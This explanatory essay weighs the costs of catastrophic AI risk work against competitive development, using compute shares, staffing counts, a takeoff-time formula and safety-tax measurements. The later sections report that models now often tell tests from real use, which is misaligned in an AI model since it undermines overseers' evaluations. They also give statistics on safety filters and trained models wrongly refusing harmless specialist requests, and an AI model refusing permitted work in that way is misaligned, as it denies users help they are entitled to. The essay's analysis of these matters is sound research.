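# Trade-offs between catastrophic AI risk work and competitive AI development

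## What is being traded against what?

Work to prevent AI catastrophes happens alongside, and often inside, the companies competing to build more capable AI. People have long disagreed about whether this work slows AI development, crowds out work on other problems or serves the companies' own interests. In September 2026 the disagreement became a political dispute in the United States. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, backed him. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. By the end of the month, critics were asking what the companies stood to gain from their warnings (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

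### Definitions

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting large-scale damage, through misuse or loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines it more narrowly. The definition, as given in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

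A model that coached a novice through making a pathogen, which then killed hundreds of people, would meet the definition. Ten thousand separate frauds at $200,000 each would not, even though the losses total twice the threshold. A lawful American military strike would also fall outside the definition, because the statute exempts lawful activity of the federal government. Fraud and military misuse are among what critics call present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do. Bias, surveillance and job loss are also in this category.

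Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides it into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, an advanced civilization with irreparable flaws, and a good outcome that later collapses permanently. An AI system that took permanent control of government and industry could therefore count even if everyone survived. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

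Catastrophic risk work is research, testing, safeguards, forecasting and policy work meant to understand or reduce catastrophic risk. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The category's boundaries are unclear, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and lesser risks.

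Competitive development is work aimed at building or selling more capable AI before rival companies or countries do. For example, a company might move chips from a long-term project to its next model in order to launch before a competitor.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the best other use of the same resources. If an engineer spends a month testing whether a model gives useful advice on pathogens, the opportunity cost is the value of what the engineer would otherwise have done, and the salary is a poor guide to it. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, the engineer would probably have worked on the next model. At a university or a charity, the engineer might have studied biased hiring software. The complaint that risk work slows competitive development and the complaint that it takes resources from research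 on present harms therefore assume different alternatives, and the same month of an engineer's time cannot have been taken from both.

How large the sacrifice looks also depends on how valuable the catastrophic risk work is. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, argued that policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent AI risks. Part of its reasoning was that systems able to threaten humanity seemed remote, since AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. That premise has not lasted. By September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described an industry in which AI's help in building the next generation of AI had become the main reason for faster progress.

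Bostrom reaches the opposite ranking by calculating expected lives saved. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people on it, then at least 10^16 human lives lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) saves 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation rests on the moral assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when people live. It also covers only existential risk, so it cannot justify all work on catastrophic risk, which under California's definition can include preventing an incident that kills 60 people.

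Two activities are substitutes when more of one means less of the other, and complements when each makes the other more useful. People who complain about catastrophic risk work nearly always assume that it is a substitute for competitive development. Whether they are right depends on what is scarce, which may be computing power, skilled staff, time before release, model performance, public attention or political influence.

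### Where the trade-off is real

Of the resources involved, computing power is traded off most directly, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot simultaneously train a stronger model or serve a customer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that at full speed gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. To double the safety share, the company can take five percentage points from either capability research or customers. In Gan's baseline, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent makes it about 5 percent slower than it would otherwise have been at the same date and level of capability. Taking the five points from customers keeps every new capability on schedule but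 leaves customers with less service.

Safety work can therefore use up a scarce resource without slowing the race. But Gan takes the growth of the company's stock of chips as given, and a company that turned away paying customers might find it harder to buy more chips.

Skilled staff are harder to classify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labor into capabilities, which leaves less for safety research. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarizes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Because the model assumes a fixed pool, more resources for speed must mean fewer for other work. That assumption is reasonable for the supply of AI researchers over a few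 months, but over several years more people can train for the work.

The trade-off between catastrophic risk work and work on present harms looks weaker still, because much of the expertise is the same. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a large body of safety work on practical problems with current systems, including adversarial robustness (keeping a model from failing on inputs designed to break it) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs interpretability with transparency, a long-standing aim of AI ethics researchers, because both address the opacity of models. Progress on that problem helps both kinds of work, though a pathogen specialist's year of weapons tests does not.

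Safety testing trades off against release speed only when it delays the launch. Companies can run some tests while they finish the product, and California's law lets a large developer publish the summary of its risk assessments on the day of release. More time can also make safety research more productive. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they get less safety research out of it.

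Safeguards can worsen or improve a model's performance. A safeguard may make a model slower or less useful, and the performance, computing power, time or money that a developer gives up for it is called the safety tax. But some customers will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancellations and damage the agencies' reputations. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement.

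Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and there is good reason to doubt that the result applies to them. A travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would be strangers to both the developer and its customers, so market pressure for safety would be much weaker. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, so the result has no bearing on the size of the safety tax.

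Public attention is nearly fixed on any given day because news bulletins have limited time. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told reporters in September 2026 that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as AI in military systems. Over longer periods, however, concern about one risk may increase interest in another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, assesses each premise of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms and finds the argument largely unsupported.

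Political influence differs from attention because a topic can fill the news without leading to a law. Before California enacted SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, citing the burden on the state's AI companies. Legislators have limited time and few favors to call in, so a campaign for one bill can keep another from passing. But a campaign can also create tools that others can use. SB 53 sets up a state system for reporting serious AI incidents, which a later legislature could extend to fraud or bias more cheaply than it could build a new one.

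### Diversion, motive and continuation

Arguments about these trade-offs tend to conflate three claims, any one of which can be true while the others are false. The diversion claim is that risk work takes effort away from something else. The motive claim is that people voice concern about the risk for strategic reasons, such as selling products or shaping rules. The continuation claim, made by defenders of the work, is that analysis of the risk should go on regardless of competition.

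A university team might sincerely fear a particular kind of AI failure and win the last block of computing time over a group studying biased hiring software. The diversion claim would be true of that team, but the motive claim would be false because its fear is sincere. If a change in how companies build models had already made the failure impossible, the continuation claim would also be false, since the team would have nothing left to find.

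A company's marketing department might draft a warning about its next model because danger makes the product sound powerful. If this took an afternoon and involved no researchers or chips, the claim about motive would be true, but the claim about diverted resources would be false. There would also be no analysis behind the warning that anyone could want to continue.

Only the continuation claim holds in the remaining case. An example is retired biologists who check AI models for dangerous advice in their spare time. They would not otherwise be working on AI development, and they have nothing to sell. When they find a flaw, the developer fixes it, which makes that model safer regardless of what a rival is doing.

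Actual positions combine the claims in other ways. The Brookings commentary accepts a version of the diversion claim but says that research on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended, "can and should continue" because work on today's failures may help with later ones.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Budgets and staffing records are evidence about diversion. Lobbying, and what companies do when a warning would cost them money, are evidence about motive. Whether findings change anyone's decisions is evidence about continuation. Proof that a company exaggerates a danger for profit would be a reason to check its numbers, but it would not show that its models are safe.

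### Studying a risk, adding safeguards and slowing down

"Catastrophic risk work" covers activities that require very different sacrifices. Studying a risk takes staff time and some computing power but doesn't change the model. A safeguard changes what the model does or who may use it. For instance, a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens has to run on every query, and it will sometimes block a biologist's harmless question. Altman acknowledged such drawbacks in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), saying that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Slowing development is a larger sacrifice because it delays all the benefits of a stronger model, including profits and medical uses.

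SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, how they apply safeguards, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple picture from Carlsmith to explain how the activities fit together. Each developer has a capability frontier, the level of capability it has reached, and a safety range, the level it can handle safely. The developer is safe as long as its safety range stays above its frontier. Study and safeguards raise the safety range, while restraint holds the frontier down. A developer whose safety research moved fast enough would never need to slow down.

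Gan's figures suggest how far safety research might reduce the risk without a slowdown. In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the company devotes more computing power to safety early on, taking it from customers, who lose services worth about two months at the period's average level. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, which would still be an appalling risk. The best plan Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. In Gan's model, slowing also keeps the company at each dangerous level for more months, with its AI open to misuse throughout, a drawback that supporters of slowing do not always mention.

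Amodei now wants both spending on prevention and pacing, which means limiting the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can keep up with. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on whether researchers have something useful to study during it.

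Studying catastrophic risks takes few resources at first, but alarming results sometimes create pressure for safeguards and then for delay. In the 2025 weapons tests, the companies got worrying results, added protections and still released the models. Adding protections was a separate decision, and the companies could weigh the drawbacks when they made it. TheVERY testing may now demand more resources, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers have to work harder to get results they can trust.

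## How much money, staff and computing power does catastrophic risk work take?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure is self-reported and covers only one week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures and that it expected them to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

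According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that the share of chips used for safety research is a poor measure of total effort, because this research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A researcher who spends a month designing a test for deceptive behavior may use hardly any computing power.

### What 6 percent is worth

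Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, allows a rough conversion into dollars. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and had operating expenses of about $17 billion (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and $3.15 billion on personnel. Most of the computing money went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

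Research and development therefore used about $4.5 billion to $9 billion of computing power in six months. If the share from that week in July held throughout, safety work accounted for $270 million to $540 million of that. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships over the same period, roughly six to twelve times as much as on computing power for safety.

According to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the half year, presumably including researchers' pay. That figure is plausible, since the company spent $12.1 billion on computing and personnel combined. On that basis, computing power for safety work cost about 3 to 6 percent of the research budget, excluding safety staff's pay.

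The hundreds of millions of dollars for safety are part of a budget that is growing very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If spending quadruples every year, it grows by as much as the entire safety share in a little over two weeks.

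Other companies have disclosed less. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. They found that two smaller Chinese companies that had recently gone public, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, each over 12 months. Their breakdown separates the final training runs of released models from all other R&D computing, but does not list safety spending separately.

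### Staff and outside funding

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 technical researchers. The field therefore grew by about 40 percent a year, and most of the added staff were not technical researchers.

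The true number is probably higher. McAleese counted organizations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) or contribute significantly to it. A commenter objected that the list lacked dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work, and McAleese agreed to add those the commenter named. Part-time contributors are also easy to miss. An academic who spends one day a week on safety should count as a fifth of a person, but may not appear on any safety organization's staff page.

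Outside funding is harder to add up because charities and governments put their grants into different categories, and grant databases leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams. The head count allows a rough estimate of the total cost. If the 1,100 people cost an average of $200,000 each per year, including overheads, the whole field would cost $220 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The $200,000 average is an assumption, and it is surely too low for safety staff at frontier developers, but even if it were doubled, the field's annual cost would equal about four days of that spending.

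### Safety's share of publications

Companies publish research even when they don't publish budgets, so publications can serve as an imperfect substitute for budget data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, but the DeepMind index began in 2023.

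Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which assigned each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to one or zero, so a paper with a 45 percent probability of being about safety counted as zero. He fitted a curve for each company showing how likely a new publication was to be about safety at each date.

OpenAI's safety share rose over time, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, which surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. He also said Anthropic might have done as much safety research as before while its product teams communicated more. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so they can't be ranked confidently from this count.

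Readers of a cross-post of Finke's count raised more basic problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Another argued that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their language models more capable, but many still publish safety work. DeepMind also does a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which it can publish freely, and this makes its safety share look smaller.

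Selective publication can greatly distort the result. Suppose a company completes 100 safety studies and 900 capability studies in a year, and publishes 50 of the safety studies and 45 of the capability studies. Safety then makes up 53 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. If the company publishes twice as many capability studies the next year, the safety share of its publications falls to 36 percent, even with no change in staffing.

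Finke acknowledged that the biggest fault of his analysis was counting every publication equally. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took twenty people a year. He suggested using preprints and weighting them by number of authors, which would help with this problem but would still miss unpublished research. Publication counts are reasonable evidence of what a company wants to talk about, but they are close to useless for measuring how much effort it diverts from capabilities.

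### Why estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as safety. At Anthropic, a monitoring system checks AI agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. Running these systems takes a lot of computing power and very little staff time. An accountant could reasonably book the expense as safety work or as an ordinary part of operating agents, much as a bank might treat fraud detection.

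Interpretability research is hard to classify too, because it also helps with present harms. Counting only work on catastrophic risk would give a smaller figure than Anthropic's 6 percent, which covers safety work generally. One commenter on Finke's count would put the useful amount at zero, arguing that none of the companies' safety work could prevent human extinction.

The percentage depends just as much on the denominator. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other exploration. If OpenAI had devoted 6 percent of that budget to safety, it would have spent $300 million, which is more than 60 percent of what it spent on training the models it released.

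Outsiders can rarely tell how much money, staff and computing power companies devote to catastrophic risk work, because companies keep the numbers private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable models were now the least transparent, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withholding even the size of their training datasets for several leading models. Safety budgets are even more sensitive. Any figure for the percentage a company spends on safety is unreliable unless it comes from a company disclosure or from someone who explains how they counted.

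### How much time would the computing power buy?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* provides a way to estimate how much safety work delays capabilities, which dollar figures don't show. The model follows a company through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Capability advances at a rate equal to research productivity at the current capability level, multiplied by research computing power raised to a fixed exponent. Productivity rises as models improve because better models help with the research. Total computing power grows exponentially, so a company that slows down has more chips when it reaches each later level, which makes up for some of the lost time.

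Adding up the research needed to cross the whole period gives the same total at any speed, since the total depends only on the technology. Gan sets the total for a company at full speed equal to the total for a company that devotes a different share of its chips to research. The result is

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

where:

- T is the length of the takeoff period in months, and T₀ is its length at full speed.
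- x is the share of all computing power that goes to capability research, and x₀ is that share at full speed.
- ε is the exponent on research computing power. At ε = 0.5, four times as many chips make research twice as fast.
- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. At γ = ln 2/12, capacity doubles every 12 months.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

In Gan's baseline, T₀ = 18 months, x₀ = 0.50 and the safety share is 5 percent. If the company abolishes safety research and moves that research's chips to capabilities, x rises to 0.55. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γT₀) = 2^(18/12) = 2.828. The square root of x₀/x is 0.953, so the right-hand side is 1 + 0.953 × (2.828 − 1) = 2.743. Capacity grows 2.743-fold in T = 17.47 months, so giving up all dedicated safety research ends the period about 16 days earlier.

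The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 5 percent. The answer is not very sensitive to the exponent, however, and Anthropic's disclosed share gives an even smaller saving:

| Computing power moved to capability research | Exponent ε | Takeoff period | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all computing power | 0.5 | 17.5 months | 16 days |
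| 5% of all computing power | 1 | 17.3 months | 22 days |
| 6% of research computing power | 0.5 | 17.7 months | 10 days |

The second row assumes that doubling the chips doubles the speed of research, and that research capacity doubles every six months, as total computing power does in Gan's model. The third row counts all of Anthropic's non-safety research and development as capability research. It gives a smaller saving than the first row because Gan's 5 percent is a share of all computing power, including the computing power used to serve customers, and is about 9 percent of research computing power.

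A delay of 16 days could still decide who comes first if two rivals were nearly level, which would matter to anyone who thinks the first to arrive wins everything. But the formula gives only the time saved and leaves out the added danger. Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, for instance through experience with the models, so abolishing the safety share would halve the rate at which the company learns about safety. Under Gan's other baseline assumptions, the company would end the period with about half as much safety knowledge, and the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that none has happened yet) would then be more than twice as high.

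### Is talent the real cost?

Even if safety work uses few chips, people may still object that it takes up good researchers. Strong researchers take years to train, so companies can't add them as easily as they can order more chips. Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). If that average also held in the first half of 2026, the company's personnel bill would cover at most about 5,250 employees in all roles. At $100,000 a month each, a hundred safety researchers would cost $60 million over six months.

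High pay is good evidence that talent is scarce, but chips can be scarce at the same time. Franzen reported that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply.

Gan's formula can give a rough estimate of the time saved by moving safety researchers to capability research, if staff are substituted for chips. Suppose that 20 percent of a company's researchers work on safety, that all of them would be equally good at capability research, and that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Moving them all to capability research would make it about 12 percent faster and shorten the 18 months to 16.8, saving about five weeks, more than twice the saving from the chips in Gan's baseline. The 20 percent is invented, but if safety takes a larger share of researchers than of chips, which Anthropic's caveat makes likely, the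 complaint about talent is stronger than the complaint about computing power.

The calculation also assumes that every safety researcher would otherwise work on capabilities, which is implausible for much of the field. Nearly half of the people in McAleese's count do non-technical work, and a specialist in legislation would contribute little to training a model. Technical researchers at charities and universities have more relevant skills, but many of them earn far less than frontier developers pay. Either the developers haven't offered them jobs or they have chosen not to take them, so if their organizations closed, probably only some of them would move into capability research.

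Safety researchers inside frontier developers, by contrast, already work for the company and know its systems, and moving to another team need not mean a pay cut. If the company closed its safety team, some would move and others would leave. For example, if 60 members of a 100-person team switched to capabilities and 40 resigned, the company would gain 60 capabilities researchers. That gain would shrink if capabilities researchers attracted by the company's reputation for safety also left, and it would disappear if 60 of them did.

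It is hard to tell whether safety missions attract that many people. Anthropic's registration statement describes its public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and some recruits no doubt care about this. But a company that pays so well would attract applicants with almost any mission. Finke heard from safety researchers he knew at DeepMind that it had become harder to get resources and permission to publish, which suggests that working on a safety team can also be frustrating.

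A mission that draws researchers from a rival helps the company but doesn't add to the country's supply, which depends more on how many people enter the field or arrive from abroad. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, so immigration is probably a bigger concern for the American talent supply than safety teams are. The safety field has also grown partly by training newcomers, and many of its fellowships reject most applicants.

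AI is changing which staff are scarce. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. As this share grows, companies can replace more research labor with computing power, and they gain less by moving a junior engineer from safety to capabilities. Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate, and was still the weakest part of OpenAI's automated research in September 2026, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The hardest people to replace are therefore senior researchers with good judgment about which experiments to run, and a safety team that employs several of them may take more away from the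 company's other research than its size suggests.

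## Do safety measures make models weaker, later or harder to sell?

A safety measure can lower a model's accuracy, use extra computing power, block harmless requests or delay a release, and all four count toward the safety tax. In recent measurements, careful developers kept the loss of accuracy and the extra computing power small. Wrongly blocked requests and delays were more serious, and they mainly affected particular groups of users, such as biologists and security specialists.

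### Lost accuracy

Companies teach a model to refuse dangerous requests partly by training it further on examples of refusals. This changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics and programming, so it can get worse at both. Recent research has focused on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data included the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the other included long reasoning about the particular request. They then measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

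| Model | Correct before | Correct after short refusals | Correct after long refusals | Harmful before | Harmful after short refusals | Harmful after long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training models on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 percentage points. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1-32B fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on long refusals lowered accuracy less but also gave less protection. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the long refusals,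 so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own output.

These losses are large, but the training was crude. The models saw nothing but refusals, so nothing rewarded them for continuing to solve problems. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mixed safety examples with mathematics, coding and other problems, and also corrected each training step. A step moves the parameters in some direction. Let g_s be the direction that most improves safety and g_r the direction that most improves reasoning. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the two conflict, and a small step along g_s makes reasoning worse. In that case the researchers replaced g_s with

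g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

which removes the conflicting part and leaves the rest. With two parameters, suppose g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2). The inner product is −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 4, so the corrected direction is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The model still makes the whole safety change to the first parameter and leaves alone the second, which reasoning needs. The correction gives full protection only when steps are very small, and small losses can still add up over a long training run.

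One training method raised the average safety score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion versions gained slightly on those tests. Five other training methods lowered the 7-billion model's average by between 2 and 6 points. However, a small change in the average can hide a loss that a particular customer, such as a software company, would notice. With the first method, the 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent.

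Older results fit this pattern. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the loss but did not remove it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer remedies, such as safety training that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave the better balance, though the table above might suggest the opposite.

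How much accuracy a model loses from safety training depends heavily on the method. The loss in leading commercial models is unknown because frontier developers rarely publish scores for versions without safety training.

### The running cost of filters

Safety training can take little computing. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs on s1.1-32B took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Filters use more over time because they run on every query. They are usually classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' queries and the main model's answers.

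*Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews such filters, reports that Anthropic's first one, from early 2025, cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent but needed 23.7 percent more computing power to answer queries. Buying that much more computing power to serve the same customers is a large expense for a company.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed for safety classifiers in stages. They started with a new classifier that read each answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better than the old system but used about 50 percent more compute. They then put a screening classifier in front of it, which used a third as much compute as the new classifier, checked all traffic and passed on about 10 percent. The compute per query was therefore 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the new classifier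 would have used alone. Newer models and better engineering brought it below a fifth.

The last reduction in compute came from linear probes. A probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes an answer, so it adds almost no compute. The finished system used one-fortieth as much compute as the compute-heavy classifier. Applied to the original 23.7 percent, these changes give 23.7 × 1.5 / 40, or about 0.9 percent. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic estimated roughly 1 percent for traffic on its Claude Opus 4 model.

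Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and less than a third of it went to serving customers. One percent of that portion is at most about $30 million. At the old rate, the filter would have cost up to $700 million.

The 1 percent covers a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wider protection adds more. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, and has described the computing required as significant without giving a figure. OpenAI also runs some of its slower safety checks while the model is answering, so that users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer may reach the user before the check finishes.

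### Harmless requests refused

Making a filter catch more dangerous requests usually makes it block more harmless ones too. On ordinary traffic, however, wrongful refusals are now rare. Anthropic's 2025 system wrongly refused about 0.38 percent of queries, and a later system from Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05 percent.

Safety filters wrongly flag specialists' questions much more often than the average user's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions in a fairly easy chemistry test and 26 percent in a hard one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes came partly from the filter's limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

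More recent models can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests, even when they are about equally cautious with harmful ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models a mixture of toxins and harmless biological sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 7 percent of the harmless sequences.

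A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has hardly any safeguards. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost none of them. A buyer who ranked models only by how rarely they refuse would put these three near the top.

Safety training can also cause false refusals, and the results of Sun and colleagues look less impressive here. They used three sets of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones (a typical example is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program). The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of these prompts, which rose to 47.7 percent after safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22.3 percent, but the safety score on two tests of harmful prompts fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

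The accuracy figures reported earlier appear to come from the version that refused 47.7 percent of these harmless questions, since the safety scores match. That model kept nearly all its mathematical skill. The prompts are deliberately tricky, so the model would refuse far fewer harmless questions in ordinary use. Still, a study that reports only reasoning accuracy can miss most of the safety tax.

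### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Delay is the hardest of the four losses to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a model had launched earlier. Two decisions Anthropic made in 2026 come closest to a natural experiment.

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Participants paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output, after using up to $100 million in free credits.

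Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the sales it gave up by restricting Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) put its April revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion, or about $580 million a week. A comparable model became generally available nine weeks later, on June 9. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by 10 percent over those nine weeks, the restriction cost about $520 million. The 10 percent is a guess, and the true figure could be well below it because Anthropic was short of computing power, so new Mythos users might have displaced customers of its other models.

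The restriction probably did little to slow Anthropic's own research, though it delayed customers' access to the new capabilities. Anthropic reported in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview that it used the model heavily for coding and generating data while keeping it from the public.

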